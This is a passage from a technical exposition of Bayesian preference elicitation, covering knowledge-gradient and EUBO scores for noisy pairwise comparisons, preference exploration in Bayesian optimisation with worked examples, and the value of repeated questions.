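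$$\mathbb{E}[u(z) \mid x \succ y] = \mu(z) + b(z)\,\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(z) \mid y \succ x] = \mu(z) - b(z)\,\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(-t)}$$

Wu and Gardner reach the same formula by identifying the whole distribution. The answer multiplies the bell curve for $u(z)$ by a normal cumulative distribution function, which skews it into an *extended skew normal distribution*. The formula for this distribution's moment-generating function was already known, and differentiating the logarithm of that function at zero gives the mean.

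An answer in favour of $x$ raises the expected utility of outcomes that tend to be good when $x$ beats $y$, and lowers the expected utility of outcomes that tend to be bad when it does. Surprising answers change expected utilities more. If $t = 1$, the decision maker picks $x$ 84% of the time, and picking $y$ shifts them about five times as far as picking $x$.

The slope $b(z)$ is the same as for comparisons that report a margin, which would reveal $T$ itself. A plain answer reveals only whether $T$ is positive, so it is easier to handle in a continuous space, where the knowledge gradient for numerical measurements has no closed form.

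A program can compute the score as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian posterior to the answers so far, and read off its means $\mu$ and covariances $k$.
2. For a candidate pair, compute $\Delta$, $s^2$, $v$ and $t$.
3. Compute $b(z)$ for every outcome $z$ that the system could recommend.
4. Find the highest value of $\Phi(t)\,\mu(z) + \phi(t)\,b(z)$ and the highest value of $\Phi(-t)\,\mu(z) - \phi(t)\,b(z)$. Their sum is $W$.
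5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other pairs, and ask about the pair with the highest $W$. To get its decision value, subtract the highest current mean.
6. When the decision maker answers, add the answer to the data and fit the posterior again.

The two expressions in step 4 are the look-ahead means, each multiplied by the probability of its answer. Using these products avoids dividing by a very small number when one answer is unlikely. If the outcomes are continuous, the program can use the one-shot method to search over the question and both recommendations at the same time.

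In the earlier example, the expected utilities are 5 for the large flat, 4.5 for the quiet one and 4 for the central one. Their variances are 1, 2 and 4, and the quiet and central flats have a covariance of −2. Suppose the error variance $\sigma^2$ is 6. For the quiet and central flats, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 10$, so $v = 4$, $t = 0.125$ and $\phi(t) = 0.396$. The slopes are 1 for the quiet flat, −1.5 for the central flat and 0 for the large one.

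The tenant picks the quiet flat 55% of the time, and that answer raises the flat's expected utility to 4.5 + 0.396/0.550 = 5.22. They pick the central flat 45% of the time, and that answer raises its expected utility to 4 + 1.5 × 0.396/0.450 = 5.32. The large flat stays at 5, so the system recommends whichever flat the tenant picks.

| Question | Recommendation after the first answer | Recommendation after the second answer | W | V | EUBO |
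|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet or central flat? | Quiet, 5.22 | Central, 5.32 | 5.26 | 0.26 | 5.53 |
| Large or central flat? | Large, 5.19 | Central, 5.21 | 5.19 | 0.19 | 5.48 |
| Large or quiet flat? | Large, 5.23 | Quiet, 5.10 | 5.18 | 0.18 | 5.47 |

The best question is the same as with error-free answers, but its decision value falls from 0.53 to 0.26. At this noise level, the tenant would name the wrong flat about a fifth of the time when comparing the quiet and central flats.

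The formula depends on the probit model. Under the logistic model, an answer still gives information only about the difference $u(x)-u(y)$, and its effect on other outcomes still follows from their covariance with that difference. But the average difference after each answer has no simple formula, so the program has to compute it numerically for each pair.

### Why EUBO is not a lower bound

Wu and Gardner remark that EUBO is a lower bound on the exact score when answers contain errors. A small example contradicts this. Suppose there are only two outcomes, their utilities are independent standard normal variables, and $\sigma = 1$. Then $\Delta = 0$, $s^2 = 2$ and $v = \sqrt{3}$, so each outcome's slope is $1/\sqrt{3}$ in size. The system recommends whichever outcome the decision maker picks, and

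$$W = \frac{2\,\phi(0)}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.461, \qquad \mathrm{EUBO} = \sqrt{2}\,\phi(0) = 0.564$$

EUBO is higher because it leaves out the utility lost when the decision maker makes a mistake, which happens about 20% of the time here. The correct lower bound is Chosen, which also equals 0.461 in this example. Lin and colleagues' limit would have guaranteed only that $W$ is at least 0.564 − 0.303 = 0.261.

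Under Gaussian beliefs and the probit model, Chosen has a formula of its own:

$$\mathrm{Chosen}(x,y) = \mu(y) + \Delta\,\Phi(t) + \frac{s^2}{v}\,\phi(t)$$

When $\sigma = 0$, $v$ equals $s$ and this formula becomes the one for EUBO. The formula allows for errors and takes no more work to compute than EUBO, but the pair that maximizes it need not maximize $W$.

EUBO isn't an upper bound for each pair either. In the example where an outcome $x$ has utility $wx$ and $w$ has a standard normal distribution, the scores are:

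| Question | EUBO | W, error-free answers | W, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1? | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.714 |
| 1 or 0? | 0.399 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| 0.1 or 0? | 0.040 | 0.798 | 0.079 |

When answers are error-free, all three questions are equally good. When errors are possible, the decision maker can compare 1 and −1 much more reliably than 0.1 and 0, so the pair with the highest EUBO becomes the best question. EUBO is above $W$ for the first pair and below it for the other two.

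Errors can even make some questions more valuable. Suppose the system will recommend either A, with utility $w$, or B, with utility $-w$, and it asks about two much worse options whose utilities differ by $3+w$. Without errors, the decision maker almost always gives the same answer, and the decision value is 0.009. With $\sigma = 2$, they pick the worse option more often, especially when the gap between the two utilities is small, so their answer carries some information about $w$. The decision value rises to 0.145, still far below the 0.798 from an error-free choice between A and B.

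### An exact step from approximate beliefs

The formula for the look-ahead means is exact if the current beliefs are Gaussian, as they are before the first answer. After that, the program usually replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian approximation, so the score starts from approximate beliefs. Wu and Gardner describe their method as an exact knowledge gradient for approximate models.

The calculation therefore doesn't exactly predict the program's estimates after the answer. In the earlier one-question example, the formula gives the true mean of 0.56, but a program that then updates its estimate with the Laplace approximation gets 0.51.

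This mismatch needn't lead to a worse question, since a program only has to rank the questions correctly. Errors accumulated in the current posterior are a bigger concern. If the approximation puts the highest mean in the wrong place, even an exact look-ahead step starts from that mistake. A skew Gaussian process would remove this approximation error because it represents the true posterior under the probit model, but Wu and Gardner leave a knowledge gradient for skew Gaussian processes to future work. They also point out that the variance and higher moments after an answer have closed forms, so the same approach could produce other look-ahead scores.

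### Close pairs and spread-out pairs

EUBO and the exact score can lead to quite different questions. Wu and Gardner compared them on the Levy function, a standard test function, with two inputs and error-free answers. Both rules found the region around the best point. EUBO then chose pairs with both options close to the estimated optimum, while the exact rule spread its pairs out, with one option on each side of it.

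The formulas explain the difference. Suppose two options have the same expected utility and their difference has standard deviation $s$. EUBO exceeds that expected utility by $0.4\,s$. With errors, the expected utility of the option that the decision maker picks exceeds it by only

$$0.4\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

If $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, these gains are 0.040 and 0.004. Moving two options closer together usually reduces $s$, so close pairs are much less useful when the rule allows for errors. Comparing points on opposite sides of the estimated optimum can be more informative, because the answer shows which way the utility function slopes and therefore where the true optimum might lie.

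After 50 questions, the best option according to EUBO's model was 0.0182 below the true maximum, and the best option according to the exact rule's model was 0.0191 below it. A difference of 0.0009 on one function is weak evidence about which rule is better in general, but it shows that an exact calculation doesn't guarantee a better result.

Wu and Gardner attribute the exact rule's slightly worse result to the noise level it assumed. The answers contained no errors, but the rule computed its scores with $\sigma = 1$. It therefore avoided close comparisons that the decision maker would have answered correctly. EUBO assumes error-free answers, which was correct here.

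### Setting the noise level

Comparisons can't separate the noise level from the scale of the utilities, so fixing $\sigma$ at 1 seems harmless at first sight. *DT-PBO* (2025), which models utilities with decision trees, shows that the pair EUBO selects depends only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance of the utilities. Multiplying both standard deviations by the same number multiplies every EUBO score by that number and leaves their order unchanged. The same is true of the exact score, since $t$ stays the same.

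The ratio of the utility's scale to the noise still has to be right. Menn and colleagues note that BoTorch's standard model for pairwise comparisons implicitly sets the noise to 1, so the kernel's output scale has to represent how reliable the decision maker is. More reliable answers require a larger output scale.

We can work out how large. If two options look equally good to the system, the chance of a wrong answer under the probit model is

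$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{s}\right)$$

For two outcomes with unrelated utilities, $s^2$ is twice the kernel variance. With $\sigma = 1$, a kernel variance of 1 means that 20% of answers are wrong. An error rate of 10% requires a variance of about 4.7, and 1% requires about 500. A program has to estimate the kernel variance from the answers, and its prior on the output scale may make such large values very unlikely. Wu and Gardner's model has a prior of this kind, which may be why it didn't adapt fully to error-free answers on the Levy function.

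Confusing the two noise conventions can cause a similar problem. In the example with two standard normal utilities, if Lin and colleagues' $\lambda$ is 1, $\sigma$ should be 1.41. Entering 1 instead raises the computed $W$ from 0.399 to 0.461.

Assuming the wrong noise level can affect the recommendation as well as the choice of question. Suppose the system in the four-option example asks about A and B:

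| True error rate | Assumed error rate | Recommendation after "B" | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | B | 9.27 |
| 10% | 40% | A | 8.20 |
| 40% | 40% | A | 8.20 |
| 40% | 0% | B | 7.98 |

If the system assumes too many errors, it ignores a useful answer and misses a gain of 1.07. If it assumes too few, it acts on an answer it should have ignored, and the recommendation is worth 0.22 less than if it had never asked. The guarantee that a free question can't do harm on average therefore depends on the answer model being correct.

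The five-item example shows how a wrong assumption about errors affects the choice of question alone. If the decision maker makes no errors but the system assumes a logistic noise level of 1, the system asks about items 3 and 4 and loses 0.005 of a possible gain of 0.124. If the noise level is 1 but the system assumes error-free answers, it asks about items 1 and 4 and loses half of a possible gain of 0.020.

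When the error rate is uncertain, overestimating it a little is often safer than underestimating it, because it mainly leads to extra questions. The Levy result is consistent with this: assuming a noise level that was clearly too high made only a small difference. But a large overestimate can make useful questions look worthless. It is better to estimate the error rate from the decision maker's own answers, for example by repeating some questions.

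A better model of the errors may help more than a better estimate of their size. The probit and logistic models both treat a near-tie as a coin toss, although a person may have no preference. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) models this indifference with a threshold learned from the data. Across a range of noise levels, the method's total regret was 42% lower than EUBO's on the Branin test function, 70% lower on Bohachevsky and 21% lower on Six-hump. The two methods model answers differently, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing better questions.

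*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) compares EUBO more directly with a variant called IEUBO, using the same neural-network model of utility for both. IEUBO did better in most cases when the utilities were noisy. Without noise, EUBO did as well or occasionally better.

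## Asking about outcomes when it is not known which can be achieved

The tenant chose from a list of real flats, but an engineer designing a car has no such list of outcomes. The engineer can set the thickness of each part of the frame, but learns the resulting mass and crash performance only by running an expensive test or a slow simulation. The best question to ask depends on which outcomes are possible, and nobody knows that in advance.

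Lin and colleagues developed EUBO for this problem, which they call *Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration*. They intended it for applications such as A/B testing, in which a company tries versions of an online service on different groups of users and measures several effects at once.

### Two models and two kinds of stage

Let $a$ be a design, such as a set of frame thicknesses, and let $f(a)$ be its outcome, which here means a list of $k$ measurements. The decision maker's utility $u$ depends only on these measurements, so the aim is to find

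$$\max_a \; u(f(a))$$

The function from designs to outcomes and the function from outcomes to utility are both unknown. One Gaussian process models the first using data from experiments, and another models the second using answers to pairwise queries under the probit model.

The method alternates between two kinds of stage. In a preference exploration stage, the decision maker answers a series of pairwise queries without waiting for new experiments. In an experimentation stage, the system tests a batch of designs chosen by expected improvement. This is the amount by which the best utility in the new batch should exceed the best so far, averaged over the uncertainty in both models. At the end, the decision maker sees the outcomes of all the tested designs and picks one.

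A simpler method, direct preferential optimisation, uses a single model to predict utility directly from designs. It doesn't use the measurements from each test, although a single test might produce nine of them. It also has to test a design before it can ask the decision maker to judge the outcome. With two models, the system can ask about hypothetical outcomes straight away.

Another option is to map the whole *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. This uses up experiments on trade-offs the decision maker would never choose. It also assumes that more of each measure is always better (or always worse), which is wrong for a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible.

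### Why impossible outcomes waste questions

The system could ignore the designs and ask about any combination of measurements within plausible limits, but most of these combinations may be impossible to achieve. For example, suppose each of $k$ measures runs from 0 to 1 and physical trade-offs keep their sum at or below 1. The achievable outcomes then fill $1/k!$ of the space of combinations, which is half for two measures, a sixth for three, and one part in 362,880 for nine.

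EUBO makes this worse if it can choose from the whole space. It would tend to select questions about imaginary cars that are both extremely light and extremely safe, and the answers might reveal little about which real car to build.

Narrower limits help, but they may exclude good outcomes that the system has not discovered yet. Even the tightest limits on each measure separately allow impossible combinations when the measures are correlated.

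### Adding an experiment to the score

The decision value $V$ measures how much a question improves the choice among known outcomes. When it is not known which outcomes can be achieved, a question can also be useful because it guides the next experiment. Suppose a car buyer is equally likely to care only about lightness or only about crash protection, and their utility is the car's score on the measure they care about.

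| Design | Lightness | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 5 | 5 |
| B (untested) | 8 or 4, equally likely | 2 |
| C (untested) | 2 | 8 or 4, equally likely |

There is time to test one more design, and the buyer can only have a design that has been tested. If the buyer isn't asked a question, design A has an expected utility of 5, and testing B or C can't improve on that. Even if B scores 8 for lightness, its expected utility is only (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

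If the system first asks the buyer to choose between the hypothetical outcomes (8, 2) and (2, 8), an error-free answer reveals what they care about. If the buyer wants lightness, the system tests B. Half the time B scores 8, and otherwise the buyer takes A, which is worth 5, so the average is 6.5. If the buyer wants protection, the system tests C, and the average is the same. The question therefore adds 1.5. It would add nothing if no experiment followed, because A is worth the same to both kinds of buyer.

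Lin and colleagues define a one-step objective with this sequence: ask a question, test one design, then receive the highest expected utility among all the tested designs. They call it $W$, but $W_{\text{exp}}$ distinguishes it from the earlier score. For a question about outcomes $x$ and $y$,

$$W_{\text{exp}}(x,y) = \sum_r P(r)\; \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{f(a)}\Big[\max\big\{m_r,\; \mu_r(f(a))\big\}\Big]$$

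Here $\mu_r(z)$ is the expected utility of outcome $z$ after the answer $r$, and $m_r$ is the highest such value among the designs already tested. The formula assumes that experiments measure outcomes without error.

This score takes two more steps to compute than the earlier one. For each possible answer, the program must find the best design to test. To judge a design, it must average over the results the test might give, and for each result it must check whether the new design beats the old ones. With 100 possible outcomes and 100 designs, simulating 32 results per design would raise the earlier count of 990,000 evaluations to about 32 million. According to Lin and colleagues, standard methods for objectives like this one take several minutes per question, which is too slow for someone waiting to answer.

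### Replacing the unknown set with one plausible version

Their solution is to simulate the outcome function once and treat the result as the truth while choosing the question. The program writes the outcome of design $a$ as

$$\zeta(a) = \mu_f(a) + C(a)\,Z$$

where $\mu_f(a)$ is the predicted outcome, $Z$ is a list of $k$ independent standard normal numbers, and $C(a)$ is a matrix that gives the errors the right sizes and correlations for that design. Choosing a question then takes five steps:

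1. Fit the outcome model to the experiments and the utility model to the answers.
2. Draw one value of $Z$.
3. Use it to calculate $\zeta(a)$ for any design, and treat these outcomes as the achievable set.
4. Search for the two designs whose simulated outcomes have the highest EUBO.
5. Show the decision maker those two outcomes, update the utility model with the answer, and draw a new $Z$ for the next question.

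With $Z$ fixed, there is no longer an average over experimental results. The outcomes of tested designs are known, so $C(a)$ is zero for them and $\zeta(a)$ equals the measured outcome. They therefore already belong to the simulated set, and the separate term $m_r$ is unnecessary. The objective becomes

$$W_{\text{exp}}(x,y) \approx \sum_r P(r)\; \max_a \; \mu_r(\zeta(a))$$

This is the original $W$, with the simulated outcomes as the possible recommendations. The pair with the highest EUBO therefore maximises $W$ when answers are error-free, and the earlier limit on the loss applies when they follow the probit model. The search is over pairs of designs, so a car with five thicknesses requires searching over ten numbers, however many measurements each test produces.

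The theorem applies to the simulated set, which may differ from the real one. In the car example, B and C can each turn out well or badly, which gives four equally likely draws:

| Simulated scores | Question with the highest EUBO | EUBO | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C both do well | B or C? | 8 | What the buyer cares about |
| Only B does well | A or B? | 6.5 | What the buyer cares about |
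| Only C does well | A or C? | 6.5 | What the buyer cares about |
| Both do badly | A or B? (tied with A or C?) | 5 | Nothing |

In the last case, design A beats both of the others on both measures, so every buyer would pick it and the question is wasted. This happens in a quarter of the draws. If each question uses a new draw, the chance of wasting two in a row is only one in sixteen.

### Two ways to draw the set

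Lin and colleagues call this method EUBO-$\zeta$. Because it uses the same $Z$ for every design, its predictions for a given measure tend to be all too low or all too high. Their other variant, EUBO-$\tilde f$, draws a complete function from the outcome model, so the errors are similar for similar designs but can be unrelated for very different ones.

Suppose a buyer cares only about lightness, and two untested designs each have a predicted lightness score of 6 with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated errors. EUBO-$\zeta$ always simulates equal scores for them, such as 7 and 7 or 5 and 5, while EUBO-$\tilde f$ might simulate 7 and 5. Over many draws, the better of the two scores averages 6 under EUBO-$\zeta$ and 6.56 under EUBO-$\tilde f$.

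If the system can test only one of these designs, it must choose before it sees either result, so it can expect a score of 6. EUBO-$\zeta$ gives this value, which is correct for the one-step objective because that objective includes only one experiment. If the system can test both designs, it can keep the better one and expect 6.56, the value EUBO-$\tilde f$ gives. EUBO-$\tilde f$ may therefore suit large batches of experiments better, although the two variants performed similarly in the simulations.

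### How the method performed

Lin and colleagues tested the method on four outcome functions, each with two utility functions:

| Outcome function | Design settings | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 |
| DTLZ2, a synthetic function | 8 | 4 |
| OSY, an engineering test problem | 6 | 8 |
| Car cab design | 7 | 9 |

Some of the utility functions had diminishing returns, and one rewarded outcomes close to a target. The simulated decision makers picked the worse option 10% of the time.

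In the first set of simulations, the system tested 16 or 32 designs, then asked questions without testing any more. After every five answers, the researchers checked the true utility of the design it would recommend. Both EUBO variants did at least as well as every other method on all the problems. Their advantage was largest on a version of OSY in which most outcomes violated at least one constraint and had almost no utility. Random questions often compared two such outcomes, so the answers did little to identify the best design.

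The closest competing method also used a simulated achievable set, but chose the question expected to provide the most information about the decision maker's utilities, and it did only slightly worse. EUBO did poorly when it could ask about any combination of measurements within the limits of each measure, even though the researchers had estimated those limits from 100 million random designs. Restricting questions to plausible outcomes therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between EUBO and information gain.

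In the next simulations, the system asked 25 questions after each of the first three batches of experiments, then tested a fourth batch. The EUBO variants found better designs than every other method except one that knew the true utility function. Direct preferential optimisation did worse, whether it chose its questions by EUBO or by *Thompson sampling*, which picks options that are best under randomly drawn utility functions. Changing the question rule made little difference, which suggests that the weakness came from using a single model of designs and utility.

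Asking all 75 questions after the first batch made no statistically significant difference to the performance of the EUBO variants. A practitioner could therefore hold one session with the decision maker and run the remaining experiments without them. Direct preferential optimisation did much worse with a single session, and its progress soon levelled off. Its questions could cover only the designs in the first batch, so they revealed little about the better designs that came later.

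In the simulations with probit errors, Lin and colleagues set the noise so that comparisons among the top tenth of designs would be wrong 10% of the time. The actual error rate depended on the questions each method selected. On OSY, it was 20% for EUBO-$\zeta$ and 11% for the information rule. EUBO favours pairs in which both options look good, which can be hard to tell apart, but it still did as well as or better than the other methods.

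### How long people took to answer

The simulations used realistic numbers of questions and errors, based on five pilot studies at Meta. The participants regularly used Bayesian optimisation to tune the ranking rules of recommender systems.

| Pilot | Design settings | Measurements per outcome | Mean answer time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 10.7 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
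| 2 | 8 | 9 | 7.8 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8.6 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 12.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 8.8 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

At these speeds, 75 questions take 10 to 16 minutes. People did not take noticeably longer to compare outcomes with more measurements. The fastest answers came from a pilot with nine measurements per outcome and the slowest from one with six.

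About 10% of the answers were wrong. These people knew the measurements well from their work, so other decision makers might be slower or make more mistakes. The pilots used early versions of the method. Their results informed the design of the simulations, but they did not test whether the final method finds better designs for real people.

### Later changes to the method

Wang, Branke and Poloczek, in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, object to showing decision makers outcomes that may be impossible, because people may be disappointed to learn that an outcome they liked is unavailable. Their version asks only about outcomes that experiments have already produced. This restriction made the original Gaussian process method perform worse in their tests.

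They more than made up for this by replacing the Gaussian process utility model with eight small neural networks in which a higher score on any measure can never lower utility. Across six test problems, this gave better results than the original method, even when the original could ask about hypothetical outcomes. A simple linear model did slightly better when the true utility function was linear. Even without the rule about higher scores, the networks beat the Gaussian process, so the rule explains only part of the improvement. The rule makes the model unsuitable for measures with an ideal middle value, such as the stiffness of a material, unless the practitioner first converts the measurement into a distance from the target.

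*Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026) builds the same rule into a different utility model and tests it on the same six problems. It chooses questions by ordinary EUBO, without Wang and colleagues' adjustment for noisy answers. Its model still improved on the original Gaussian process and often matched the neural networks, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the utility model.

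*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) covers problems with at least four objectives, and its questions are also only about observed outcomes. It assumes that the decision maker's preferences are a mixture of a few types, each with its own weights on the objectives. These types are like the three possible tenants in the flat example, except that the system has to learn both the weights for each type and how common each type is.

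*LILO* lets the decision maker reply in ordinary language. A language model turns the replies into pairwise preferences between tested outcomes, and a Gaussian process learns from these preferences. When the language model can label only a few pairs, EUBO helps select them. One written message was as useful as 8 to 16 comparisons, and the advantage of written messages was largest in the early rounds. A sentence such as "safety matters more than weight" applies to many pairs at once. However, another language model simulated the decision maker using a description of the true utility function, so real people might give vaguer or less consistent replies. *LILO* also returns to a single model that maps designs to utility, which lets it handle outcomes, such as texts, that are hard to describe with a few numbers.

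Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, combine the separate stages. They use one score to choose two designs, test both and ask which outcome is better. The score is the sum of the expected information about outcomes, the expected information about preferences and the predicted utility of the better design. On a problem about placing energy sources in a power grid, the method's best design had an average utility of 7.0 at the end. Four versions of the scheme with separate rules for questions and experiments scored between 5.8 and 6.9. The version that scored 6.9 used EUBO throughout and was ahead on average over the whole run, so it would be the better choice if the experiments might end early. The version with periodic EUBO-$\zeta$ questions scored 5.8.

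The system could also choose when to ask and when to experiment. Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, divide the knowledge gradient of each possible action by its cost and choose the action with the highest ratio. Their problem differs in that the utility function is known and an expert compares designs to help predict their outcomes. For the comparisons, they extend Wu and Gardner's exact formula to designs with several measurements.

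On a test function with six inputs, where an experiment used five times as much of the budget as a comparison, comparisons took up 95% of the first quarter of the budget and 4% of the last quarter. When an experiment used half as much of the budget as a comparison, the method made no comparisons. Haltia and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the system must also learn the utility function.

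## Knowing when one question ahead is not enough, and when to stop

In the four-option example, B is better than A with probability 0.3, and the system starts out recommending A. When 40% of answers are wrong, a single answer of "B" would not change the recommendation, so asking one question about A and B has a decision value of zero. Two answers of "B" in a row would change it.

Suppose the system plans to repeat the question and the errors are independent. Each answer "B" multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each answer "A" divides them by 1.5. Switching to B gains 5 if B is better and loses 4 if it isn't, so it pays once the odds have risen by a factor of (0.7 × 4)/(0.3 × 5) = 1.87. "B" therefore has to lead by at least two answers, which raises the odds by a factor of 2.25. With two questions, both answers must be "B", and together the questions are worth

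$$0.3 \times 0.6^2 \times 5 \;-\; 0.7 \times 0.4^2 \times 4 \;=\; 0.540 - 0.448 \;=\; 0.092$$

| Times the system asks "A or B?" | Total decision value | Average per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.315 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.776 | 0.039 |

With more and more questions, the total approaches 1.5, the value of a single error-free answer.

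A rule that looks one question ahead uses only the first row. Every other question in the example also scores zero, so the scores give the system no reason to ask about A and B. If it breaks the tie by asking about C and D, its beliefs about A and B don't change and the next round is tied again, which could repeat forever.

The first question about A and B is useful because an answer of "B" raises the decision value of asking again from zero to 0.20.

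All of this depends on the errors in a person's answers being independent. A person who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it, and then the extra questions add no information. Asking about similar outcomes instead of identical ones may help if the model links their utilities.

### The S-shaped value of information

Frazier and Powell (2010) studied this problem for numerical measurements in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*. The value of repeated measurements often follows an S-curve, where the first few add little, later ones add more, and eventually each new one adds less.

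Ratings show where the curve bends. Suppose one flat's expected utility is $\Delta$ below that of the leading flat, whose utility the system knows. The trailing flat's utility has variance $\sigma_0^2$, and each rating has an error with variance $\tau^2$. With $r = \tau^2/\sigma_0^2$, the value of $n$ ratings is

$$V_n = s_n\, f\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s_n}\right), \qquad s_n = \sigma_0\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+r}}$$

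where $f(z) = \phi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)$, as in the formula for a single rating. If we treat $n$ as continuous and set the second derivative to zero, the curve bends at

$$n^* = \frac{r}{8}\left(k - 1 + \sqrt{k^2+14k+1}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

Below $n^*$ returns increase, and above it they diminish. Noisier ratings and a wider gap both move the bend to the right.

*Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) plots an example with $\sigma_0 = 1.5$ and $\Delta = 5$. The curve flattens almost from the start when the standard deviation of the measurement error is 1, and is clearly S-shaped when it is 2.5. The formula gives bends at about 1.5 and 9.3 measurements, respectively.

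Pairwise queries do not always produce the S-curve, contrary to their claim that it arises whenever a measurement has only two possible results. With 10% errors, for example, the first question about A and B is worth 1.07 and a second adds only 0.12. But two-valued answers do make the problem worse, because a plain answer can be worth exactly zero.

Economists had already noticed increasing returns to information, starting with Radner and Stiglitz in 1984. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) gives general conditions that produce them. According to *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024), the result depends on how we measure the amount of information. One natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, and another almost never does. In preference elicitation, the measure that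 matters is the number of questions the decision maker has to answer, and on that measure returns can increase.

One consequence is that a system can have too many options. Frazier and Powell found that with many identical alternatives, ignoring some is often better than spreading the measurements equally. Powell and Ryzhov describe a case with 50 measurements and up to 50 alternatives. When the measurements are accurate, measuring all 50 once works best. At the highest noise level they show, picking eight arbitrarily and concentrating on those works better. The advice applies less to a Gaussian process, which also learns about outcomes that are not in any of the questions.

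### Why error-free answers avoid the trap

If answers are error-free and the system may ask about any pair, some question has positive value unless the current recommendation is certain to be best. To prove this, let $x^*$ be the recommendation and ask about $x^*$ and another outcome $y$. $W$ is at least as large as EUBO, so

$$V(x^*,y) \;\ge\; \mathrm{EUBO}(x^*,y) - \mathbb{E}[u(x^*)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(y)-u(x^*),\,0\}\big]$$

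The right side is positive whenever $y$ has some chance of being better than $x^*$. If $x^*$ isn't certain to be best, at least one outcome on a finite list has such a chance. The same is true in a continuous space if the utility functions are continuous. Any outcome that beats $x^*$ is then surrounded by others that also beat it, so checking a countable grid of points is enough.

Astudillo and colleagues derive a minimum gain from this. If there are $M$ outcomes, any two differ in utility by at least $\delta$, and the recommendation has probability $p$ of not being the best, some question is worth at least $\delta p/(M-1)$. For the three flats, $\delta = 2$ and $p = 0.8$, so the guaranteed gain is 0.8, while the best question is worth 2.8.

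A positive score gets the system started, but it can still choose a poor sequence of questions. Suppose four types of decision maker are equally likely and there are five options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Type 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Type 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With one question left, the best question compares option 1 with the compromise and has a $W$ of 6.25. But it separates type 1 from the other three, and one more question can't tell three types apart, so the one-step rule reaches an average utility of 7.75 after two questions. Comparing options 1 and 2 has a $W$ of 5.5, but it splits the types into two pairs. A second question then identifies the type, and everyone gets an option worth 10.

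When answers are noisy, EUBO can have an advantage over the exact score because EUBO doesn't account for errors. When 40% of answers are wrong, it still selects questions about A and B, which is the right series of questions in this case.

### What the guarantees cover

The knowledge gradient is optimal by definition when only one measurement is left. This also holds for noisy comparisons in a continuous space, provided the program computes $W$ correctly and finds its maximum. Most of the other guarantees assume numerical measurements with normally distributed errors.

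For a finite list of alternatives, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved in 2008 that the rule finds the best one in the limit of infinitely many measurements. Their 2009 paper extended this to correlated beliefs. With independent beliefs, the rule succeeds because an uncertain alternative always has a positive score. If the system neglects it while the scores of the others shrink towards zero, its score eventually becomes the highest and the system measures it. With plain answers, a score can be zero while there is still something to learn, as with A and B, so this argument fails. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide to research by Powell and collaborators, lists a convergence proof for continuous spaces, but it too is for numerical measurements.

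The 2008 paper also bounds the rule's loss for finite budgets. A simple version of such a bound follows from the slopes $b(x)$ in the formula for ratings. One measurement can add at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x b(x)\,Z\big] = \frac{\max_x b(x) - \min_x b(x)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

In the earlier rating example, where the slopes were 1, 0 and −1, this limit is 0.80 and the actual value was 0.28. The rule chooses the best first measurement, and later measurements can't make the result worse on average. Its total loss is therefore at most the sum of these limits over the remaining measurements.

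The limit on a single step also holds for a comparison under the probit model if the current beliefs are Gaussian. The sum is harder to extend to comparisons. The system can calculate in advance how much each rating will reduce the variances, but the reduction from comparisons depends on the answers, and the beliefs stop being Gaussian after the first answer.

Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove that the rule achieves at least $1-((N-1)/N)^N$ of the best possible gain from $N$ measurements, or about 63% when $N$ is large. They calculate this gain as if the system had fixed each allocation of measurements in advance. The guarantee requires submodularity, which here means that a measurement never becomes more valuable because the system has made others. They prove that submodularity holds for two alternatives with independent beliefs and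 equal expected values. The question about A and B violates it, because asking once is worth nothing but asking a second time adds 0.092. In such cases a one-step rule may gain nothing, so no fixed percentage can be guaranteed.

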